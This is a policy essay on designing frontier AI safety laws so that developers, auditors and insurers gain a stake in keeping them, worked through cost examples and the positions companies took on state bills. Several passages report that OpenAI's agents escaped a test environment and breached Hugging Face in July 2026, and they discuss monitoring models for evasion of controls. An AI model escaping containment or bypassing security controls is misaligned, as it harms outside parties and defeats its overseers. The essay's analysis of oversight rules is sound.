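# Designing AI safety rules so that developers and intermediaries gain stakes in keeping them

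## What a stake in a rule is

AI safety rules are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to look for severe dangers in those models, publish how they deal with them, and tell a public authority when something goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois have adopted such laws since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. After a rule is adopted, a later legislature can repeal it, a higher level of government can override it, or the agency in charge can fail to enforce it. Whether it lasts depends largely on whether anyone with political influence would be worse off without it.

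An AI safety law meets that condition less easily than, say, a pension law. Pensioners know who they are and receive a payment every month, whereas a law against rare disasters protects everyone a little, and most people will never notice.

A party's *stake* in a rule is what the party gains if the rule stays, compared with whatever would most likely replace it. A rule's *constituency* is the parties that have a stake in it and can act politically to keep it. In many cases, whether a party has a stake depends on what the replacement would be.

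The frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. The rules bind them directly. Auditors check, for a fee, whether a developer has done what the law and its own safety plan require. Insurers sell cover against losses that an AI system might cause. Cloud providers own the data centres where developers train and run their models. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider. Auditors, insurers and cloud providers are *intermediaries*, meaning that they stand between developers and the public and a rule can draw on their services. State governments write the rules, and their attorneys general take violators to court.

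### The rules at issue

California moved first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The act targets catastrophic risk, which its text defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, an amount of computing that few companies can afford, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit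 catastrophic risks, update it every year, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in late 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 survey of the American rules. The legislature has since amended the act, which now shares its definitions and thresholds with California's.

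Illinois came third, in July 2026, with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which follows the same template and adds to it. Large developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The larger addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a significant step beyond the California and New York acts.

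The European Union reached a similar result by a different route. Its AI Act of 2024 is largely a product-safety law, but it covers general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter because, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University notes, they do not fit the product framework. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

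| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; fullest duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same thresholds | Safety framework and incident reports on the California pattern | January 2027 |
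| Illinois SB 315 | The same thresholds | The same, with faster incident reports and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic risk also testing, mitigation, security and incident reports | 2 August 2025; the Act as passed held back fines until August 2026 |

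These laws mostly require disclosure. A company that has published its framework and its report can comply fully with the California act and still release a model that alarms people. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats mandated transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That may well be sound regulatory advice, but such rules cost a large developer little and, so far, pay hardly anyone, so they give few people a reason to defend them.

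### Five ways to undo a rule

People usually think of a rule ending by repeal, which is fairly uncommon. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a 2013 article by Patashnik and Zelizer on why some reforms last, cites an estimate that an American spending programme has a one-percent risk of termination in each of its first ten years, or a little under ten percent over the decade. The risk is higher when the party make-up of Congress has changed since the programme was created. The estimate may not apply to regulations, which have no budget line to cut but often have no recipients to complain either.

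A rule is overridden when a higher authority makes law on the same subject, which leaves the rule on the books but without force. In the United States, federal law can override state law in this way, which is called preemption. Congress had already failed twice to preempt state AI rules when the White House published its own framework for doing so in March 2026 (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*). Illinois's SB 315 similarly reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot write its own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

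Dilution weakens a rule's contents while keeping its name. The RAISE Act has already been diluted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version that the New York legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of some models. The amended act follows the California template, which contains no such bar. Dilution can also go on for decades. Congress removed many special tax breaks in the Tax Reform Act of 1986 but left its own procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, and then let the loopholes back in one at a time.

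Delay is common when a statute leaves the details to agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, told regulators to write hundreds of rules. By 3 September 2013, Patashnik and Zelizer report, 280 of the deadlines had passed and the regulators had missed 61 percent of them. Lobbying was a major cause of the delay. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the act.

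Non-enforcement is the least visible of the five. The Dodd-Frank Act greatly enlarged regulators' work, but Republicans in Congress then declined to raise their budgets much, and Patashnik and Zelizer remark that the public hardly sees this sort of weakening. There is already one ambiguous case under the AI rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. This was non-enforcement if the officials read the threshold too timidly, but if they read it correctly, the weakness is in the drafting of California's act. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so a company or group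 that wants to keep the rule may not know it needs defending.

### How a policy makes its own defenders

In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Scholars now use the term *policy feedback* for the way a policy, once in force, changes who wants to keep it and how strong they are. *Policy Feedback*, a 2022 review of the field by Béland, Campbell and Weaver, dates the term to the 1980s. The idea's best-known form comes from a 1993 essay by Paul Pierson, who treated policies as a cause of politics as well as a result, which is how political scientists had mostly seen them. He used "resource effects" for the ways a policy gives people money and access to officials. He used "interpretive effects" for the ways it changes how people understand their own position and what they expect of government.

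Patashnik and Zelizer build on these ideas by adding two institutional factors, whether the state has the capacity to carry out the policy and whether the policy's opponents keep their positions of power. Combining this with Patashnik's earlier work on reforms after enactment gives three processes that can make a rule hard to remove.

The simplest way to create supporters is to give people benefits, and this works best when the benefit is large, arrives early and goes to people who know they are receiving it. Social Security, the American public pension, nearly failed because its benefits were set to start too late. The act of 1935 started the payroll tax in 1937 but retirement benefits only in 1942, so people would have paid for five years before receiving anything, and the programme was losing ground to a rival scheme of old-age assistance that paid at once. Congress moved the first payments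 up to 1940 and later made them more generous. Size matters as much as timing. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant for about a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress had gathered the votes to pass it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same money. No one received enough to care about, and within a few years the programme was merged into another funding stream.

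Firms expect the rule to last, so they reorganise, hire, buy equipment and choose markets to suit it, and going back would cost them again. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their management and business strategies for open competition, and older carriers that couldn't adapt merged or went under, leaving companies that suited the new rules. A firm's stake is the expense or loss that repeal would bring from then on. It does not include money already spent, since repeal would not return that money.

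Opponents end up divided or weakened. The airline act abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected carriers from competition, so an airline that wanted the old order back had no agency to lobby. Weakening can also be more personal. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson invited the leaders of the American Medical Association, whose cooperation with the new Medicare programme was in doubt, to what they thought was a press conference about Vietnam. When a reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, Johnson told the senior man present to answer, and the doctor promised that the association would obey the law.

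Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, is the standard example of success. It was running within a year of passage. Patashnik and Zelizer attribute Johnson's boldness to his confidence that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. Congress has supported the programme fairly consistently ever since, even though its costs have strained the federal budget. Some of its sponsors also hoped that Medicare would lead to coverage for other groups, but the feedback didn't extend that far.

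By contrast, another law for the same beneficiaries failed. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which added prescription drug coverage. President Reagan had agreed on the condition that older people pay for it themselves. A rise in an existing premium covered a third of the cost, and a new premium that rose with income tax covered the rest, costing the richest up to 800 dollars extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every older person would owe the full 800 dollars. Support collapsed even among poorer people, who stood to gain the most, and about a year after passage Congress repealed the act by large margins.

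This case suggests that handing out benefits is not enough. The act had passed overwhelmingly, and it served the best-organised group of beneficiaries in American politics. Patashnik and Zelizer note that even the richest would have paid less than the insurance value of what they received. They blame misinformation, which clearly did damage. Historians of the episode often add that many better-off retirees already had similar cover through former employers. If so, the insurance value of the new benefit overstated what those retirees stood to gain, because they would have had much the same cover without the act. The two explanations are compatible, because people act on the stake they believe they have and judge it against the alternative they expect.

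It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI safety rules. Most studies of feedback concern social programmes with millions of recipients, and the field has tended to pick cases where feedback did appear, as Andrea Campbell, one of its leading figures, has complained. Béland and colleagues add that scholars have paid much less attention to feedback that undermines a policy. Patashnik and Zelizer are pessimistic about relying on the direct beneficiaries of rules with thinly spread benefits, because each has too little at stake to organise. They think lasting support can still come from a change in institutions that favours the common interest, or from firms that supply services under the policy and come to protect their income from it. They list the Clean Air Act among such reforms that lasted. An audit duty like the one in Illinois could gain support from firms in this way, but nobody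 will earn a fee under it until the duty begins in 2028, and the early history of Social Security is a warning about what can happen before then.

Dodd-Frank is the closest case to a rule that binds a few powerful companies, and when Patashnik and Zelizer wrote in 2013, the signs that banks had gained a stake in keeping it were mixed. Banks had spent heavily on compliance and were preparing to separate their trading operations from ordinary banking, which would have been expensive to reverse. But members of Congress had introduced bills to remove the separation requirement. The industry did not seem to want full repeal, which would have made the politics less predictable. It preferred a weaker act that relaxed the limits on its most profitable investments but kept enough supervision to give the banks cover. An industry can therefore have a stake in being regulated without having a stake in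 keeping the existing rule.

### Support, reputation and penalties

A stake is easily confused with three other things that also make people speak well of a rule, or keep to it.

Many people and groups support AI safety rules but would lose nothing in particular if the rules ended. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a December 2026 podcast essay, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. He also ranks AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the backlash in the November 2026 elections. Three advocacy organisations sponsored SB 53 in the California legislature, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded a large coalition behind them of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, along with one developer, Anthropic. Such support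 gets laws passed but is less dependable afterwards, because the groups have other causes and the public's attention moves on, while the companies that bear the costs deal with the rule every working day. Support can still help after a law passes, as it surely has with the Clean Air Act, but unlike a stake, it cannot be expected to grow because the rule is in force.

A developer may win customers because they believe it is careful, but this reputation adds to its stake in a rule only if it depends on the rule. It might depend on it if customers trusted a safety claim solely because the law made somebody check it. If they would trust the developer without the law, it would keep their trust after repeal. In September 2026, for example, the leaders of six technology companies joined a White House accord that asks them to set up internal monitoring teams, use outside auditors and give a board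 committee oversight. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding, so the signatories would keep any credit they earned from it even if every state law were repealed.

Penalties give a developer a reason to obey a law while it stands, but no reason to want it to stand, since repeal would remove both the penalty and the duty. In Illinois, for example, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Raising the fine does not change the developer's incentive to favor repeal. A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would charge up to $3 million a day for a repeat violation, which PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* puts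 at $90 million over 30 days. A company at risk of such a fine would obey more carefully and might lobby harder for repeal. However, a developer that complies anyway may welcome fines on a careless competitor, and if those fines are worth money to the developer, they are part of its stake in the rule.

### When a party fights

Having a stake does not mean acting on it. Lobbying, litigation and advertising cost money, and the rule may survive without them or fall in spite of them. A party that reasons about its own interest defends a rule when

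stake × rise in the rule's chance of survival > cost of the effort.

The stake here is the total over the years the party cares about. The rise in the chance of survival is the difference this party's effort makes, given what everyone else is doing. If the rule is already safe, or sure to fail, the rise is near zero and even a huge stake justifies no effort.

To apply the test to an invented example, suppose a safety rule costs developer A 5 million dollars a year in staff, testing and paperwork. It also protects 30 million a year of A's profit, because without it some customers would go to a cheaper and less careful competitor. If the alternative is no rule at all, A's stake is 25 million a year, or 125 million over five years. A campaign that costs 10 million and raises the rule's chance of survival by 20 percentage points is worth 20 percent of 125 million, or 25 million, so A can expect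 to gain 15 million by fighting for the rule. Any increase above 8 points would cover the campaign's cost. If A discounts future money by about 10 percent a year, the campaign is still worth roughly 19 million, well above its cost.

Now suppose that the rule's opponents propose a weaker substitute instead of plain repeal. The substitute costs A little and keeps most of its customers in place, so A would be 24 million a year better off under it than under no rule. A's stake in the original rule shrinks to 1 million a year, or 5 million over five years, even though neither the rule nor A's business has changed. The same campaign is now worth only 1 million to A, so A doesn't campaign, and it may even have helped to draft the substitute.

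If a 10-million campaign buys 20 points, A needs a stake of more than 50 million over five years, or 10 million a year, so it fights as long as the substitute is worth less than 15 million a year to it. Uncertainty about the substitute can raise A's stake. If A thinks it equally likely that the 24-million substitute passes or that nothing does, the expected alternative is worth 12 million a year and the stake is 13 million a year. The campaign is then worth 13 million, only 3 million more than it costs, and A fights. Opponents are therefore more likely to keep A out of the fight if their substitute looks certain to pass, and defenders who want A's help benefit from casting doubt on it.

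The same test applies in reverse to opponents of the rule. A developer that loses 8 million a year to the rule loses 40 million over five years, so an attack that cuts the rule's chance of survival by 20 percentage points is worth 8 million to that developer.

This test simplifies real decisions. Nobody knows the 20 points; a company relies on guesses from its lobbyists, who have their own reasons to be optimistic. The Catastrophic Coverage Act shows that beneficiaries can be wrong even about whether they gain or lose from a rule. Governments do not maximise profit, so a state's stake is something like authority, fee income or credit with voters, which can only be roughly estimated. The test can still help identify whether a rule design changes the benefit while the rule lasts, the value of the likely replacement, or the price and effect of a campaign.

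The three state laws share a template, so if one were repealed, the other two would still impose most of the same duties. If Illinois repealed SB 315, a large developer would still have to publish a framework and report incidents under California law, and do much the same under New York law from January 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) raises the possibility that the converging state laws could become a national standard in effect, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are. A developer therefore has little to gain or lose from most of the Illinois act by itself. The exception is the yearly audit, which neither of the other two states requires yet, although RAISE Act 2.0 would. If a federal statute displaced all three laws at once, none would be left to replace the others, so a developer that is indifferent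 to repeal in Illinois could have a great deal to gain or lose in Congress, depending on what Congress put in place of the state laws.

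## Developers that already comply

Much of what the three state laws require began as company policy. Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling extreme risks, since 2023. With each new model, it also releases a "system card" describing what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar practices before any American law required them. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it noted that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, similarly described it in a press release on the California State Senate website as codifying voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field".

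A rule that requires what a firm already does costs that firm little. This removes a reason to oppose the rule but gives the firm no reason to spend money defending it. The firm gains only if the rule also makes its competitors pay for precautions they had been avoiding, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

### A firm that complies and a firm that does not

In an invented example, developers A and B are of similar size. A already spends 20 million dollars a year on safety tests, security and published reports, and the rule adds 1 million a year for filings and legal review. B has no such programme, and to comply it would have to spend 15 million to build one and then 12 million a year to run it. Without the rule, B puts the money it saves into lower prices and faster releases, and wins customers who would otherwise bring A a profit of 6 million a year. With the rule, those customers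 go back to A.

| Effect of the rule (millions of dollars) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running cost, per year | −1 | −12 |
| Profit from customers who move, per year | +6 | −6 |
| Net effect, per year | +5 | −18 |
| Building the programme, once | 0 | −15 |
| Five years, if B has not yet built it | +25 | −105 |
| Five years, once B has built it | +25 | −90 |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a campaign costing 10 million changes the rule's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Defending the rule is worth 5 million to A, less than the campaign costs, so A stays out. Attacking it is worth 21 million to B before B builds the programme and 18 million afterwards, so B attacks in either case. A rule can therefore leave the careful firm better off and still have only its opponents lobbying.

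The table leaves out the 20 million that A already spends, on the assumption that A would spend it with or without the rule. A's stake depends heavily on that assumption. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" in order to compete. Suppose A would do so after repeal, cutting 12 million a year from its programme and keeping its customers. Including the 1 million it would save on paperwork, A would be 13 million a year better off without the rule. If *p* is the chance that A would cut, its yearly stake in the rule is 5 − 18*p* million, which falls to zero when *p* is about 28 percent. A company that expects to relax its own standards after repeal therefore has no financial stake in the law, however good its present record.

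Disclosure duties may also cost a rival far less than 12 million. Under the state laws, each developer writes its own safety framework, so B could write one that promises little. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that several published frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The audit in Illinois's SB 315 checks only whether a developer has kept to its own framework, so a developer that promised little will pass easily. If compliance cost B 2 million a year instead of 12 million, and customers returned to A in proportion, A would recover 1 million a year in profit. A pays the same amount for the paperwork, so its stake would be zero.

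### How long the spending holds

A firm has less reason to seek repeal once it has spent money on compliance, because that money is a *sunk cost*. The effect is strongest when starting costs are large compared with running costs. In the table, the building cost was a small part of B's burden. Suppose instead that B had to spend 60 million at the start and 3 million a year afterwards. Its five-year burden before building would still be 105 million, but only 45 million would remain once it had built the programme. Attacking the rule would then be worth 9 million to B, less than the 10 million the attack would cost.

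This is only partly good news for safety rules, because much of AI compliance can't be built just once. Tests and safeguards designed for one generation of models can fail on the next. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* recounts that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of their isolated test environment through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since spoken of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards and said that the safeguards "require meaningful compute". Spending on computing time is hardly a sunk cost, since a firm released from the requirement could use the same machines for other work the next day.

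For a firm that already complies, the savings from repeal depend more on how long its compliance purchases last than on their price. Suppose a reporting system costs 10 million dollars and lasts five years. At a random moment it has two and a half years left on average, and until it needs replacing, repeal would save the firm only the upkeep. A set of tests that costs the same but lasts six months has three months left on average. Keeping it current costs 20 million dollars a year, which repeal would start saving almost at once.

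Some compliance assets would outlast a law's repeal. Once a company has set up an incident-reporting channel and a whistleblower line, keeping them open costs little. Repeal would let the firm save money by cutting compliance staff, but those staff have their own reason to argue inside the company for keeping the work, and a firm that dismissed them might struggle to hire equivalents later. A developer whose contracts promise business customers that it will follow its published framework would also stay bound until those contracts end. All this is inference, because SB 53 only took effect in January 2026 and no one has yet seen a frontier AI law repealed.

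One compliance framework can also serve several laws. Anthropic intends the framework it published in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to incidents. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy continues as a voluntary document. Like the overlap between the state laws, using one framework for several laws leaves Anthropic with little to gain or lose from the repeal of any one of those laws.

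### What the developers did on three bills

Developers with published safety policies have not consistently backed the three main state bills, so low compliance costs are not enough to win support.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers and industry groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Opposed, 21 August 2024 | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support on 21 August 2024 | Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns |
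| SB 53, California, 2025 | Asked on 12 August 2025 for federal or EU commitments to count as compliance; called for a stronger law on 21 August 2026 | Endorsed, 8 September 2025 | Two business groups opposed; three more opposed unless amended |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Supported, May 2026 | Supported, May 2026 | Three technology trade groups opposed; Google, Meta and xAI gave no immediate comment when it passed |

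Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test large models for catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter that called for federal regulation instead, arguing that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. The letter also said that OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House "reinforced our existing practices". Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", which he said asked large developers only to do "what they've already committed to doing" (Payment Expert, 2024). By his account, OpenAI opposed a bill that would have required little change from it.

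SB 1047 went beyond the voluntary commitments by adding requirements such as outside audits and a new state board. In a letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It later complained of the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Meta warned Wiener that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Newsom vetoed the bill. Even a law that only codified the commitments would have constrained these companies, because a firm can revise a voluntary policy whenever it likes but cannot revise a statute. Anthropic has since named this as an advantage of SB 53, which it says ensures that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensifies.

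Sources disagree about OpenAI's position on SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against the bill, but Diario TI observes that its letter to Newsom never mentioned SB 53, and describes a change of emphasis since then. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, the year of SB 1047. In the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both. Its proposal would have cut its own compliance costs under the state law to nearly zero, while leaving the full duties on any developer that had made neither commitment.

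In Illinois, by contrast, both companies hired lobbyists in the state capital and took part in closed negotiations over SB 315 (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said that such state laws were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". The X Radio reports that the House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and that both companies had supported it throughout. Google, xAI and Meta gave no immediate comment for *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* (Perlo, 2026).

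Opposition to SB 315 came from trade associations and focused on the audit. NetChoice (2026) testified that there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for such audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the governor to veto the bill over the same requirement (CCIA (2026)). Their objection bears on the codified-practice argument because a legally required yearly outside audit was new for every developer. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported it. It may have helped that the audit checks each firm against promises it wrote itself.

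### OpenAI's request of August 2026

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a report in Politico, calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. That is true of the period since the law passed, but Anthropic, when it endorsed the bill in 2025 before it passed, had already asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules.

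SB 53 had not covered the attack itself, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amendment to SB 53 had also exempted risk assessments for models that companies use only internally from public disclosure, and left developers to send the state confidential summaries. The law already required developers to assess the risk that a model might evade oversight during internal use, and OpenAI's proposal would also require them to watch for such evasion.

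The sequence fits both mechanisms described above. By 18 August OpenAI had reported that it was tightening containment, widening its monitoring and slowing some training. Three days later it asked the state to make monitoring compulsory for its competitors as well, which would make every large developer bear a cost that OpenAI already bore. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could form a "moat" around established companies, particularly if they later reached smaller ones. He also thought that the protections might be needed, and saw no contradiction between the two. AI Squared sells AI control systems, the kind of product the rule would require, so Kimura has a small stake in it himself.

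OpenAI risked little with the request because it came late in California's legislative session, when lawmakers had little time left to act on it that year. In September, however, OpenAI went further. It backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

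### Why positions changed

Companies have also moved away from regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, notes that throughout 2023 AI companies said they were worried about safety and favoured regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a congressional hearing that regulation was "essential", but about fifteen months later his company was lobbying against SB 1047. The institute also faults Anthropic for wavering over the bill. It argues that the companies supported regulation only while the political mood favoured it.

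OpenAI could reply that it was consistent, since it had asked for federal rules and opposed a state bill. But in 2025 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, complained that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation, and said he suspected it really wanted to "make the number of bills go down". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes him and also cites a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties. Brundage's suspicion fits 2025 better than 2026, when OpenAI backed new duties in two states, though a company that wants fewer bills overall might still support a few that match one another.

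That possibility is close to OpenAI's own explanation, that state laws can serve as a template for a national one, which the company calls "reverse federalism". The timing fits, because by May 2026 Congress had passed no frontier AI law and the states were legislating anyway. Moore's sources at the Illinois statehouse said that the industry preferred aligned state laws to a patchwork, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would both rather have a single federal regulation. This explains OpenAI's support for SB 315 better than the idea that the law codified its existing practice, because the audit was new. It also implies that the support is temporary, since a company that backs a state law as a draft of a federal one has no obvious reason to defend the state law after Congress passes a version the company finds acceptable.

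Fear of a stricter law probably contributed to developers' support for SB 315 in Illinois. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had first introduced a Senate version of a stricter House bill, which added duties to protect children using chatbots. She moved to SB 315 after hearing what Moore's article calls "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. OpenAI supported the milder bill. Anthropic supported both, so fear of the stricter one cannot explain its choice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also opposed a liability bill that OpenAI backed in April. But supporting the child-safety duties was cheaper for Anthropic than it looks, because ChatGPT has many more consumer users than Claude, so OpenAI would probably have borne most of the cost.

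OpenAI endorsed SB 315 two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain why the company turned towards state regulation. Public pressure does explain OpenAI's requests in August, which closely match what had just gone wrong. A company under criticism also gains from showing regulators and investors that it wants safer development, whether or not the legislature acts.

Sincere concern is the hardest explanation to test, because a company can issue the same statement out of worry or self-interest. Considering the costs helps a little. If Anthropic meant to include itself in its warning about the pressure to "dial back", the company was asking for a law that would stop it from saving money, which a firm with no concern for the outcome would be unlikely to do. But it may have meant only its competitors, in which case the warning is an argument about rivals' costs.

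Better evidence would come from choices that burden a company more than they burden its rivals, or from lobbying that the public doesn't normally see. State and federal disclosure filings show whom a company pays to lobby and on which bills, but often not which side it took. The strongest evidence would be a developer spending money to keep state laws it has endorsed when a federal bill offers it lighter duties.

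## Legal protection in return for compliance

A safety rule can give developers a reason to support it, whatever their other motives, if firms that comply receive a benefit that no other law provides. Repealing the rule would end the benefit along with the duty. Most AI proposals of this kind offer protection from lawsuits, known as a *safe harbour* or liability shield.

Legal protection is valuable to developers because they can already be sued. Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, almost certainly covers some harms from AI, though courts are only beginning to work out which. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes tort law as the default way the United States governs frontier AI development.

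### What the firm receives

Many suits against a developer would depend on whether it was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The weakest protection is a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, under which the court assumes that a developer that met the standard was careful unless the injured person proves otherwise. With an *affirmative defence*, the developer has to prove that it complied, but if it does, it wins the case even against evidence of carelessness. Ball notes that many states already give defences to companies whose products met federal standards. *Immunity* bars the claim altogether. Unlike these protections, which prevent a loss, government contracts and tax credits bring in money, so their value depends on how much the firm sells.

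In a hypothetical example, developer A expects to lose 40 million dollars a year to lawsuits over its models. Small incidents account for 10 million of this, and the other 30 million comes from a 1.5 percent chance each year of a disaster costing 2 billion. Meeting the safety requirement costs A 5 million a year. Without the rule, A would face ordinary liability.

| Protection | Share of liability removed (assumed) | Saving per year (millions of dollars) | A's stake per year, after compliance costs |
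|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of reasonable care | 25% | 10 | 5 |
| Affirmative defence | 60% | 24 | 19 |
| Immunity | 100% | 40 | 35 |

Assuming the same campaign as in the earlier examples, A would fight for a stake only if it were worth more than 10 million a year. A would therefore fight for the affirmative defence or the immunity, but not for the presumption.

Legal protection is worth most to the richest firms, because plaintiffs sue whoever can pay. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He argues that if Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it was to blame. A small company has less to gain from protection because it would go bankrupt long before it paid 2 billion. Protection therefore gives the strongest stake in the rules to the companies with the most political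 influence.

However, companies have a stake in the immunity rather than the safety requirement. Company A would be 5 million a year better off with the same immunity and no requirement, so it would defend the law against repeal but might still lobby to lighten the requirement. Drafters can add a clause that ends the immunity if a court strikes down the requirement, but they cannot stop a later legislature from amending one and keeping the other.

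### A market in private regulators

Ball's framework is the most developed version of the exchange. He wrote it as a think-tank fellow, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026 as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* He drew heavily on *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

A legislature, preferably Congress, first sets up a commission. Some members would hold seats because of their office, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and politicians would appoint the rest. The commission licenses private organisations that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. Each licensed body writes its own safety and security standards. A developer can join one of these bodies or remain under ordinary tort law. If it joins, the body certifies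 that the developer meets the standards and audits it once a year.

In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm from other people's misuse of its models. The developer remains liable for accidents on its premises, for breaches of statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection law, and for what its models do when it runs them itself. Ball's example of the last is a model that escapes from an internal system and harms outsiders, so the framework would not have protected OpenAI from a suit over the Hugging Face breach.

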